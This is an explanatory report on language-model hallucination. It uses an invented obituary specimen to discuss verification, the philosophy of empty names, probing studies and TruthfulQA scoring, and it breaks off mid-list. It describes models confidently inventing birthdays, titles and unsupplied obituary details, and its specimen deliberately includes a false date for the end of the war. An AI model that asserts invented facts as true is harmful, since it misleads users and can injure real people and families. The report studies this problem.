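# Obituaries and other unverifiable biographies generated by language models

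## What a generated obituary contains

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They can produce the life story of a person who never lived, including dates, towns and grandchildren. Researchers usually class such text as hallucination, meaning model output that is plausible but false or without any basis. They usually measure hallucination by checking a model's statements against sources. This check tends to fail for an ordinary private person, because no archive or newspaper holds anything that would confirm or contradict the story.

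The obituary below is a specimen written for this report. Delbert Hanswick is an invented person.

> Delbert Hanswick died on March 9, 2019, at the age of 84. He was born in Dayton, Ohio, to Emil and Rosa Hanswick. He started school during the Second World War, which ended in 1946, and finished high school in 1952. He worked as a machinist for 31 years. In 1958 he married Joan Pruell, and they had two children, Carol and Dennis. He sang bass in his church choir. He is survived by his wife, both children and five grandchildren.

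A claim is a single statement of fact taken out of a longer text so that a reader can check it alone. The specimen yields twelve:

1. Delbert Hanswick died on March 9, 2019.
2. He was 84 when he died.
3. His birthplace was Dayton.
4. His parents were Emil and Rosa Hanswick.
5. He started school during the Second World War and finished high school in 1952.
6. He worked as a machinist for 31 years.
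7. He married Joan Pruell in 1958.
8. The couple had two children, Carol and Dennis.
9. He sang bass in his church choir.
10. His wife, both children and five grandchildren survived him.
11. Dayton is in Ohio.
12. The Second World War ended in 1946.

The first ten claims are about Hanswick, so a reader can check only the last two in an encyclopedia. Claim 11 is true, and claim 12 is false because the war ended in 1945.

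How to divide the text into claims is partly a matter of choice. Claim 8 could be three claims (two children, one named Carol, one named Dennis). The text also implies some facts without stating them. Claims 1 and 2 together put Hanswick's birth between March 1934 and March 1935, which fits a man who left high school in 1952. That fit shows only that the story is consistent with itself, though a careful reader might take it as evidence that the story is true.

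Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, broke down obituaries in much this way. They collected data on 167 famous scientists, made altered versions in which some facts were wrong, and had GPT-3.5 write an obituary from each record. Then they wrote one question for every property in the data and had the model answer from the obituary's text alone, or reply "Unknown" if the text gave no answer. With ordinary prompting, the answers exactly matched the data 69% of the time, and 79% when the prompt included two worked examples. This method needs an answer key, which the researchers had because they supplied the facts, but nobody has one for Hanswick.

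### How a model writes one

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A rare surname like Hanswick would probably take several tokens too.

In the definition that Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use, a language model is simply a probability distribution D over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

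D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

The same model can score an existing text or write a new one. The program writes by sampling, which means it repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. After "he is survived by his", for instance, "wife" might have a probability of 0.6 and "sister" 0.03 (made-up figures), so the draw will usually give "wife". Two common settings adjust the draw. A low temperature concentrates it on the most likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9 restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

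Sampling makes the details of an invented life arbitrary but also coherent. One sample may include Dayton and another Toledo. Once the model has generated "Dayton", however, the probability of every later word depends on it, and "Ohio" becomes very likely.

Predicting the next word is different from writing a whole sentence. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a made-up sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins, who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones.

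The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in that text. The resulting base model continues text, but it has not been trained to consistently answer questions or admit ignorance. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers, declines or asks questions. O'Connor (2024), in *Generative LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, calls pure language models and instruction-tuned ones "two pretty different variants".

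In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models openers with almost no content, such as "Let's think step by step." When the opener was inside the usual chat template, the hidden formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns, the models often replied with a question about what the user wanted to think through. Without the template, they carried on writing.

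### Four situations

The specimen could come out of a model in quite different circumstances, and whether anything has gone wrong depends on which.

- Situation A: a base model writes the text with no prompt at all.
- Situation B: a user asks an assistant for a sample obituary.
- Situation C: a user asks who Delbert Hanswick was, and the model does not know.
- Situation D: a family asks for an obituary of a real person, and the model adds details that nobody supplied.

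Situation A is a laboratory case. Kalai and Vempala call it unconditional generation and use it because it rules out a misleading question as the cause of the error. The output is very mixed. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) records the most likely text that several models produced from an empty start. The Llama 3 8B base model gave a multiple-choice arithmetic question, and the Mistral base model began a guide to the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Kwon and Zou took 256,000 samples from sixteen models, using 36 short openers with no topic in them. The GPT-OSS models wrote mostly programming and mathematics. The Llama models leaned towards literature, which made up 9.1% of their output, and one of their samples is a story about characters named Kerry, Jimmy and Aisling. Some of the sixteen models are post-trained, so the study only approximates situation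 A. The argument here does not require obituaries to be a common result.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes small base models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, gives an example closer to the specimen. One model continued the newspaper opening "We are informed from Warsaw that" with the arrest of a certain Spirydonowicz, then an appeal for donations towards dinners for the poor, and then a joke in which an officer stabs the narrator and waves a tail. A larger model in the same series wrote plausible news items without contradictions. Someone named Spirydonowicz may well have been arrested in Warsaw, but the generated sentence is not evidence of it.

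In situation B, the user is asking the model to invent details. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop a model from confidently stating falsehoods, but they explicitly except requests for fiction. A funeral director who wants a template needs a placeholder name, and "Delbert Hanswick" will do. Claim 12 would still be a minor flaw, because a sample obituary doesn't need to get the war wrong. The boundary of situation B is not always clear. Philadelphia magazine, for example, printed AI-written obituaries of the journalist Victor Fiorillo in several tones, including a "witty" one, as a game that used a real person's name.

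Most hallucination research concerns Situation C. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Kalai could identify these errors at once because he exists and knows his own birthday, but there is no such person to check an answer about Hanswick.

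Situation D has become common. FlowingData (2025) quotes a Washington Post report in which an executive of Passare, a maker of funeral-home software, said that its AI tool had written tens of thousands of obituaries in the United States within a few years. People also generate them privately. According to Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026), Donna Guthrie, who had recently turned 80 and had lost her brother in May, asked ChatGPT to write her own. Because the draft is about her own life, she can correct it better than most people could.

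Programs that write biographies were adding unsupported facts before chatbots did. *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata* (2017) describes a system that turned database entries into sentences. Its developers had to mark the facts in its output as correct, incorrect or extra, because some of what it wrote had no basis in the entry. An obituary tool can avoid this, and families may prefer a dull obituary to one with invented facts. When a reporter for Vice typed mostly fake details into an obituary service called Finding Words, the result largely repeated her own words, and she compared it to filling in a Mad Lib.

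To illustrate D with the specimen, suppose a real Delbert Hanswick has died and his children supply every detail in the obituary except that he sang in a choir. The model adds that detail because men in obituaries often sing in choirs.

### Contradiction and lack of grounding

Kalai and Vempala quote a dictionary that defines "hallucination" as a plausible but false or misleading response, but they acknowledge that researchers do not clearly agree on what counts as one. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mention that the term is also commonly defined as output that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. The choice of definition hardly matters in their mathematics, because they assume the training data contain no errors, and data that are all true cannot support a falsehood.

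The choice of definition matters a great deal for Hanswick. Claim 12 is a hallucination because it is false. The first ten claims have no grounding in situations A and C, so they are hallucinations under the second definition. Under the first definition they count only if they are false, and it is not obvious that a statement that refers to no real person is false. Here, "hallucination" covers both false and ungrounded claims.

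Hallucinations can also be classified by what they conflict with. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the user's prompt. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai and Vempala use slightly different terms. Closed-domain hallucination is fabrication relative to a document given to the model, such as an article to summarize, and open-domain hallucination lacks grounding in the training data.

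The two pairs do not quite correspond, and the choir is a case where they differ. If the family's notes give Hanswick's age as 84 and the obituary gives it as 86, the obituary contradicts its source. If the obituary mentions a choir and the notes do not, the statement is unsupported but does not contradict the notes. In situation C there are no notes, so the choir contradicts nothing in the prompt or anywhere else, and a definition of error that relies on contradiction will not count it as an error.

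Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since anyone who can check the output against the source can also filter out the mismatches. In situation D, a program or a relative can compare the draft with the notes and delete the claim that the dead man sang in a choir. This check would remove the claim even if the model had guessed correctly, because it tests only whether the notes contain it.

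### Why an obituary makes a good test case

Obituaries follow a rigid form. An obituary writer for the Tampa Bay Times, in an article for Poynter, lists the usual details as birth, place, parents, family, death and accomplishments, plus a little about who the person was. The wording also repeats. In a table of frequent phrases in *Identifying missing dictionary entries with frequency-conserving context models* (2015), "he is survived by his" and "is survived by his wife" rank fifth and sixth among five-word phrases. They come just below "the new york stock exchange" and "for the first time in", which suggest newspaper text. *Automated Extraction of Mortality Information From Publicly Available Sources* reports 7,375,229 obituaries gathered from the web. Web training data could easily include enough of them for a model to learn the pattern thoroughly.

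Obituaries fit many details into this rigid format. For *Construction of Genealogical Knowledge Graphs From Obituaries*, He, Yao and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark up 1,700 real obituaries from the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. The annotators found 27,108 names, 25,557 family relationships and 7,161 places of residence, or about sixteen names, fifteen relationships and four residences per obituary. They also found 1,557 death dates and 1,379 ages for the deceased. Hanswick's obituary is thin by comparison, with six named people. The pattern is regular enough that a neural network trained on these texts and some synthetic sentences could extract the names and relationships with about 95% precision.

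Obituaries are useful for testing because almost every clause makes a claim that could be wrong, whereas a poem about grief makes few such claims. Hardly any of an obituary's claims follow from a rule. For example, a reader can't infer a daughter's name from her father's job as a machinist.

Most people in obituaries also leave little other public record. Historically, as He and colleagues note, genealogists kept detailed family trees only for royalty, religious groups and famous people such as politicians and scientists. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about training data, where Einstein's birthday appears many times but another person's may appear only once, for example in an obituary. A search that finds nothing on Delbert Hanswick is therefore weak evidence that he never lived, because searches for many real machinists would also find nothing, or only one short notice.

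## Whether statements about nobody are true, false or neither

Even a reader who knew for certain that Delbert Hanswick never lived would have to decide what to call claim 9, that he sang bass in his church choir. It isn't true, but calling it false is a little odd, because that suggests Hanswick existed and sang another part or wasn't in the choir. The choice matters to any benchmark that, like TruthfulQA, counts an answer as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false.

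Philosophers of language have argued about such sentences for more than a century. They call a name without a bearer an empty name. A stock example is Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but which does not exist. Vulcan may be a better comparison for Hanswick than Sherlock Holmes is, at least in situation C, because the astronomers were not telling a story.

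### False or neither

Bertrand Russell would have called claim 9 false. In "On Denoting" (1905) and later work, he treated an ordinary name as short for a description. For Hanswick that might be "the machinist named Delbert Hanswick who was born in Dayton to Emil and Rosa". A sentence about "the" so-and-so then makes three claims together: at least one person fits the description, at most one person does, and whoever fits it sang bass. In symbols, with H for fitting the description and B for singing bass:

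∃x (Hx ∧ ∀y (Hy → y = x) ∧ Bx)

Nobody fits the description, so the claim that at least one person does is false, which makes the whole sentence false. The first ten claims are all false for the same reason.

Russell could also explain why "false" sounds odd. "Hanswick did not sing bass" can mean either that there was exactly one such man and he didn't sing bass, which is false, or that there was no such bass-singing man, which is true. A fact-checker who marks claim 9 false is committed only to the second reading. "Delbert Hanswick never existed" is also true, since it means that nobody fits the description. The drawback is that "Hanswick was born in Dayton" and "Hanswick was born on the moon" are equally false, so the obituary gets no credit for being plausible, though perhaps it shouldn't.

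Gottlob Frege held in 1892 that such sentences have no truth value. He took the truth value of a sentence to depend on what its parts stand for, so a sentence about what Odysseus did has none if "Odysseus" stands for nobody. P. F. Strawson reached a similar verdict in "On Referring" (1950) by looking at how people talk. Someone who uses a name takes for granted that it has a bearer. If it has none, the speaker has not made a claim, and the question of truth does not arise. This fits conversation quite well, since a person who knew the facts would answer claim 9 with "there was no such man" rather than "no, he didn't".

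On Frege's premise, the sentence "Delbert Hanswick never existed" should have no truth value because it contains an empty name, yet it is plainly true. Strawson later qualified his observation about conversation, accepting that people readily call some sentences about nonexistent people false when the topic is something real, as in a report that the king of France visited an exhibition yesterday. Similarly, if a model named a particular Dayton choir and listed Hanswick among its basses in 1985, someone could search the choir's records, fail to find him and call the statement false.

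Kripke argued for the gap in another way in *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a lecture he gave in 1973. If a sentence expresses a genuine proposition, we should be able to say of any possible situation whether the proposition would be true in it. Sentences about Sherlock Holmes fail this test. Charles Darwin might have become a London detective and done everything Holmes does in the stories, but that would not have made him Holmes. Many other possible people could have done the same things, and nothing picks out one of them as the man the name stands for. Claim 9 fails too, because many possible machinists from Dayton sing bass and nothing determines which of them would have to sing for the claim to be true. Kripke thought the argument applied, with the necessary changes, to mistakes as well as fiction. This matters for language models because it is often unclear whether anyone is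 pretending.

### Pretence and truth in a story

Two other well-known accounts were built for novels. In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), John Searle argues that people who assert something commit themselves to its truth, should be able to give evidence for it, and should believe it. A novelist only pretends to assert, without taking on any of these commitments, and deceives nobody because readers know the convention. If claim 9 is a pretended assertion, anyone who complains that it is false misunderstands what the writer was doing.

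In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), David Lewis described a sense in which a statement about nobody can still be true. He read many sentences about characters as though they began with "in the story". Kripke makes a related point with an imaginary school test on *Hamlet*, in which a pupil should mark "Hamlet was indecisive" true and "Hamlet was married" false. Lewis's rule, roughly, is to consider the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and to take those that otherwise differ least from the real world. Whatever holds in those worlds is true in the story.

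By this rule, the first ten claims are all true in the obituary. So are some things the text never states, such as that Hanswick was born in 1934 or 1935 and that he had a heart. Whether he was left-handed is probably not settled. Claim 12 is false in the real world but true in the obituary, because the text states that the war ended in 1946. The prefix is therefore little use for detecting errors, since almost any consistent text is true according to itself.

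### How the verdict changes with the situation

Situation B, where a user asks for a sample, fits Searle's and Lewis's accounts best. The request sets up the pretence, and if a model cannot pretend, the user can, by treating the text as a template. Kripke would even allow that something called Hanswick exists. He regarded fictional characters as abstract entities that exist because people have written certain works, somewhat as nations exist because of what people do. So there could be a fictional character named Hanswick even if there was never such a man. However, names of real things still refer to those things in fiction. Kripke holds that "Napoleon" in *War and Peace* refers to the real Napoleon. "Dayton" and "the Second World War" in the specimen therefore refer to the actual city and war, and claim 12 remains false.

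In situation A, a base model writes the same words with no request and no starting text. It is hard to identify anyone who asserts claim 9 or pretends to assert it. Searle's account requires someone to pretend, and Lewis's requires someone to tell the story. Russell's analysis could still make the claim false, but only if the words form a meaningful sentence. If a person later posts the text as a real death notice, that person asserts the claim.

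Situation C divides into two cases that can look identical on the screen. In one, the user made up the name to test the model. The question looks sincere, the answer is phrased as an assertion, and no convention of fiction covers it. Russell would call the first ten claims false, while Frege, Strawson and Kripke would find no truth value. They could still consider the answer harmful, because it strongly implies that a man named Delbert Hanswick lived in the United States and died in 2019. That implication only mentions the name, as a label that somebody bore, so it has a truth value on all of these theories, and it is false. A fact-checker who restated the claims in this form ("a man named Delbert Hanswick worked as a machinist for 31 years") would avoid most of the dispute about empty names but would still need evidence.

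If the user instead saw the name on a gravestone and wants to know about the man buried there, the question is about him, and the answer is most naturally read as being about him too. Each claim in it is then true or false. The wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were likewise false claims about a real person. Whether the model's answer has a truth value may therefore depend on where the user found the name, and the model usually doesn't have that information.

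Situation D involves no empty name, because the obituary is about a real man. Claim 9, the model's addition about the choir, is true if he sang bass in it and false if he didn't, even if none of his surviving relatives can remember. This is compatible with all the theories, and none of them makes the model's guess acceptable.

### A real man who happens to fit

Cases where an obituary matches a real person by coincidence are harder to judge. Suppose the training data contained no text about any Hanswick and the model put the name together by chance, but a real Delbert Hanswick was born in Dayton and worked as a machinist. Is the obituary about him?

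Kripke discusses almost exactly this case when he considers the notice in many novels that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. He takes this to mean that even if the story were, by chance, true of exactly one real person, the names in it would not refer to that person, because no historical connection links him to the writer's use of the name. If the person sued, a judge who accepted that the match was an accident would rule against him, though Kripke later added that people had told him English libel law might be more favorable to the plaintiff. Conversely, a scholar may think that nearly everything in the Book of Jonah is legend and still hold that Jonah existed, because a chain of speakers leads from the modern name back to him. On this account, claim 9 is not about the real machinist, even if he did sing bass in his church choir all his life.

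A descriptivist, who thinks that a name stands for whoever fits an associated description, may disagree. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that people's use of names works as Kripke says but that ChatGPT's does not. He thinks that the program is not part of the chains of communication that connect human speakers and that it treats names more or less as descriptions. He also thinks its sentences can have truth values, because its designers meant it to produce true answers. If he is right, a real man who fits the description well enough could count as the subject of the text. Wheeler relies partly on what ChatGPT told him about its own workings, which is weak evidence, but he also points out that training uses texts as data about sequences of words.

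The descriptive view is hard to apply because it is unclear how much of a text must fit a person for the text to be about him. The real machinist matches the obituary in name, town and job, but suppose he never married. Claim 7 might then be a false statement about him, or it might be a reason to think that the obituary was never about him. The view also has the strange consequence that the more mistakes a text contains about a person, the less it is about that person. It would also be strange to count a perfect match, with all ten claims correct, as accurate reporting when the model had never received any information about the man.

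Kripke's side has its own difficulties when the writer is a model. A novel has a notice or at least a cover to mark it as fiction, and a chatbot's answer usually has neither. If the machinist's daughter found the text online, she would take it to be about her father and would have little reason not to. (Invented text can harm real people with the same name whether or not it refers to them.) The historical connection is also very hard to check. If one short death notice for the real man was in the training data and made the model more likely to produce "Hanswick" after "Delbert", the match was not pure coincidence, but few people outside the developer could find out.

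One way to distinguish the two men is to deny that they share a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the option of treating each "Alice" as a separate name with the same spelling but its own convention for what it refers to. The real machinist's name would then refer to him, and the name in the specimen would refer to nobody. This seems right about what the text refers to, but readers can only go by the spelling and the details, so the descriptivist probably better explains how they will interpret it.

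### Whether a model's words refer to anything

All this assumes that model output can be about things. A sceptic may say that a model's words have no connection to the world, because the model receives only strings of symbols and has never met a person or visited Dayton. If the sceptic is right, even claim 12 is not strictly false until a reader interprets it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, try to block that argument. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke who sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Yet Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him comes from a single mistaken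 line of text. If knowledge or acquaintance determined whom his word "Peano" referred to, it would refer to Gödel or nobody. They argue that it refers to Peano because the history of the name in Luke's community leads back to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen then suppose that a model learns from the same mistaken line and produces the same sentence. People had already used the words in its training text to refer to things. If reference depends on this history, the model's ignorance of Peano is no more of an obstacle to referring to him than Luke's is. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant way, and whether it needs at least a minimal intention to use words as others do.

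Koch (2025) goes further in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, arguing that names in model output can inherit their reference from the training data even if models have no mental states. Wheeler rejects the comparison with human borrowing, pointing out that a count of how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would be the same whether or not the books expressed propositions. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial", and Koch has since defended it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds the worry that an appeal to history alone makes reference look too simple, as if it were only a historical link between an output and an object.

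Hanswick is a simpler case than Peano because, by assumption, no earlier writer had used "Delbert Hanswick" for anyone, though earlier writers had used "Delbert" for many different Delberts and "Dayton" for the city. The name therefore refers to nobody on both the most generous of these theories and the sceptical one, but the two theories differ on the rest of the sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how the rest of the sentence could have a meaning. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the machine made the copy by accident. A model writes new sentences, so copying alone can't explain their meaning. But its output also depends systematically on whether its training text was intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They suggest that a new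 sentence can inherit meaning from its copied words together with this dependence. For example, a program that swaps names at random might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. By the same reasoning, "sang bass in his church choir" has its usual meaning in claim 9, even though the subject of the claim refers to nobody.

An invented name can still refer to a real person. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for the person, and state facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. Such a reference can't come from earlier uses of the name in the training text.

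They consider whether it might come from the intentions of the people who gave feedback in post-training, the model's creators, the user who wrote the prompt, or the reader, and they have doubts about each. For instance, they think "Marion Starlight" would still have referred to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt, with no user to intend it. The model itself might also have intentions, and they argue that anyone who gives some credence to a behaviour-based theory of belief and intention should count the case as evidence that it does.

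None of these sources would make the name "Hanswick" refer to anyone in situations A or B. The feedback and the creators' plans are too general to pick out one man, and the user in B wants a placeholder. An intention in the model would not be enough by itself, since Conan Doyle had many intentions and "Holmes" still refers to nobody. Only the reader could change the result. If readers' understanding fixed reference, the obituary might be about the real machinist when his daughter reads it and about nobody when anyone else does.

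### Looking for a third category inside models

Researchers can test whether a model processes statements about nonexistent things differently from false ones without settling the philosophical question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) did this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models included both base and chat versions and had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

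The dataset contains 22,655 statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean, each labelled true, false or neither. About half are negated, as in "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia". The invented names in the "neither" class came from a Markov chain, a simple program that learns which short groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names and then samples new ones. For cities, it used groups of three letters and produced 500 names. A check against a geographical database left 310, and a Google search reduced these to 219. Pairing them at random with invented countries gave sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

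The researchers' definition of "neither" differs from Frege's. Let K be the knowledge a model acquired in training, φ a statement, and ζ and ξ two thresholds:

- true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false: P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither: both probabilities fall below their thresholds

"Neither" means that the model has too little to support either the statement or its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a model might never have encountered Bissau in training. For that model, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" would be neither, even though it is false. Statements about an obscure but real machinist would also be neither, as would statements about an invented one.

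The researchers looked for the three classes by training probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. Probes trained only to separate true from false did badly on the invented names. Even with an added procedure that let them abstain, they often confidently labelled "neither" statements as true or false. A probe with three classes did much better, and the researchers' own version, which examines every token in a sentence, also transferred best from one subject to another. The directions it found for "true" and "false" did not lie along a single line. On a measure that would be close to 1 if they did, it scored 1.93 out of a maximum of 2.

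Asking the models directly worked less well. They tended to favour one answer, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often. This bias does not show that the model follows Russell's theory of names, under which statements about nobody are false.

The researchers also changed the models' internal numbers along the direction for "true". This shifted the probability of the correct ending more than the probability of a random one, with a standardized effect of 0.439 for their probe and 0.155 for the simplest alternative. This is decent evidence that models use the direction for "true" when they produce text. The test did not cover the direction for "neither", which a probe might detect even if it has little influence on what a model writes.

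The "neither" probe might detect a lack of support for the statement, or just the unfamiliar spelling of names like Staakess. A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), bears on this by adding statements from well-known fiction. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" describes no real city, but Bikini Bottom probably appears many times in the models' training data. Eustapor, in the invented land of Oklanian, should not appear there.

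The researchers tested 21 models. In the behavioural part, they told each model in the prompt to take 100 fictional or synthetic statements as true, then asked whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model had accepted before and no longer accepted. For cities, the median rate was 0.51 or 0.53 with synthetic statements, depending on how the researchers had built the names, 0.27 with fictional statements, and 0.17 with only the fictional statements that are correct within their stories. For word definitions, the corresponding rates were 0.49 and 0.67 with synthetic statements, 0.34 with fictional statements, and 0.29 with only those correct within their stories.

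The changes inside the models were far smaller than the changes a prompt full of strange place names caused in their answers. When the researchers retrained their probes with the fictional or synthetic statements relabelled as true, retractions stayed below 2% for cities and below 8% for definitions. The models' answers also suggest that they don't treat all "neither" statements alike. Bikini Bottom and Eustapor are equally unreal, but the difference in their familiarity had a large effect.

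*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), a later study of 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, interprets "neither" as suspended belief, the state of someone who neither accepts nor rejects a statement. For each statement P that a model believed, according to the probe, the researchers probed sentences of the form "Given x, P," where x was each other statement that the model did not disbelieve, including the suspended ones. The stability of P is the fraction of these sentences in which support for P stayed above the model's threshold for belief.

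Across models, the median of the average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. The researchers then compared pairs of beliefs that a model held about equally strongly, and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). Most of the individual results are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 and included zero in 24. The study concerns how firmly models hold beliefs about real things, so its interpretation is the part most useful for Hanswick. A model that has suspended belief about a man has a good reason to say that it doesn't know who he was.

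None of the three studies tested anything much like an obituary. "Staakess" looks odd to a person and presumably yields unusual tokens, but Carol, Dennis and Joan are very common names in American text, and even "Hanswick" resembles an English surname. The synthetic sentences also join one invented thing to another, while the specimen places an invented man in a real city with a common job. A model's general knowledge supports much of this, since people do come from Dayton and machinists do marry. How a probe would classify "Delbert Hanswick was born in Dayton" is unknown, and the result could well differ from the one for "Staakess is located in Marbate".

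The filtering would also be hard to repeat for people, because an empty search result is weak evidence that a private person never lived, so some of the "invented" people in such a test might be real. The models are fairly old and small by current standards. The newest in the 2026 study came out in March 2025.

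## How informative truth differs from plausible detail

If a user has made up the name Delbert Hanswick, claim 9 isn't true on any theory of empty names, but it is much more specific than "I don't know". Declining to answer would score better than the obituary on a test that only penalizes falsehood, but worse on one that only rewards detail. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) therefore scored truthfulness and informativeness separately.

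TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions are designed to elicit falsehoods that people often write and that a model is therefore likely to imitate. For example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck.

An answer is truthful, by their definition, if and only if it "avoids asserting a false statement". It is informative if it provides "information that reduces uncertainty raised by the question". Refusing to answer is truthful, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by replying "No comment" to everything. Here are four possible answers to "Who was Delbert Hanswick?", from a user who made up the name:

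| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | "No such man existed." | "I don't know." |
| **Not truthful** | The specimen obituary | "The Second World War ended in 1946." |

Only someone who knows where the name came from can give the top-left answer. The specimen is untruthful regardless of how one treats empty names, because claim 12 gets the end of the war wrong. Claim 9 by itself is harder to classify. The scoring guide has a separate label for answers with no truth value and gives them 0.5 points, the minimum score that counts as truthful.

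A false answer can score well for informativeness. In the guide, "Watermelon seeds are poisonous" scores 0.7 as a partial answer to a question about swallowing them, so the specimen would presumably score 1.0. A refusal scores 0.1 if the question has an answer and 1.0 if it has none, such as who won the 2032 presidential election. The score for "I don't know" would therefore depend on whether Hanswick existed, even if the model had the same evidence in both cases.

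The published results are dated, but they show how far truthfulness and informativeness can diverge. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, truthful answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%, while informative answers rose from 72.7% to 97.6%. A prompt telling the largest model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain raised truthfulness to 58%, the highest of any model in the study. However, answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so most of the improvement came from answers that gave little information. A human participant's answers were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

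Lin and colleagues' definition of "informative" can be read as requiring a text either to reduce the reader's uncertainty or to bring the reader closer to a fact. A reader who believes the obituary becomes less uncertain about where Hanswick was born, but doesn't get any closer to a fact. Theories of information differ on whether that makes the obituary informative.

### Three senses of information

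Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how surprising a signal is. A signal with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, called its surprisal. A birthday is one of 365 days, so it carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, if all days are equally likely. The "March 9" in claim 1 carries the same amount. With the made-up probabilities used earlier for the word after "he is survived by his", "wife" (0.6) carries 0.7 bits and "sister" (0.03) carries 5.1. Surprisal does not depend on meaning, so eight random letters carry about 38 bits, more than four birthdays.

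Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1952 to measure what a sentence says instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) sets out their theory, in which the content of a sentence is the set of possible worlds that it rules out. If p(s) is the probability that sentence s is true, before any evidence, they define two measures:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

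inf(s) = log₂ (1 / (1 − cont(s))) = −log₂ p(s)

Given that Hanswick existed, "Hanswick died on a March 9" rules out 364 of 365 equally likely possibilities, so its cont is about 0.997 and its inf about 8.5 bits. Shannon's formula gives the same number of bits, but inf depends on the statement's meaning rather than its wording. A model may assign a lower probability to the string "the ninth of March" than to "March 9", even though both have the same content.

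The inf of independent facts adds up. Suppose there is a 1 in 64 chance that a man like Hanswick was born in Dayton and a 1 in 4 chance that he had two children. The two facts carry 6 bits and 2 bits, or 8 bits together, and the chance that both are true is 1 in 256. Each added detail therefore makes an obituary more informative in this sense and less likely to be true of any particular man. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted that "A false sentence which happens to say much is thereby highly informative". They also accepted that a contradiction has infinite inf because it rules out every world, so an obituary in which Hanswick died in both 1990 and 2019 would be more informative by this measure than the specimen.

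Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, thinks this shows that something is missing. In his definition, a statement counts as information if and only if it consists of data that are well formed, meaningful and true. He argues for the truth requirement by starting with the most permissive view, that every statement is information, and tightening it until the odd results disappear:

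1. Tautologies have to go, because nobody learns how a coin landed from "heads or tails".
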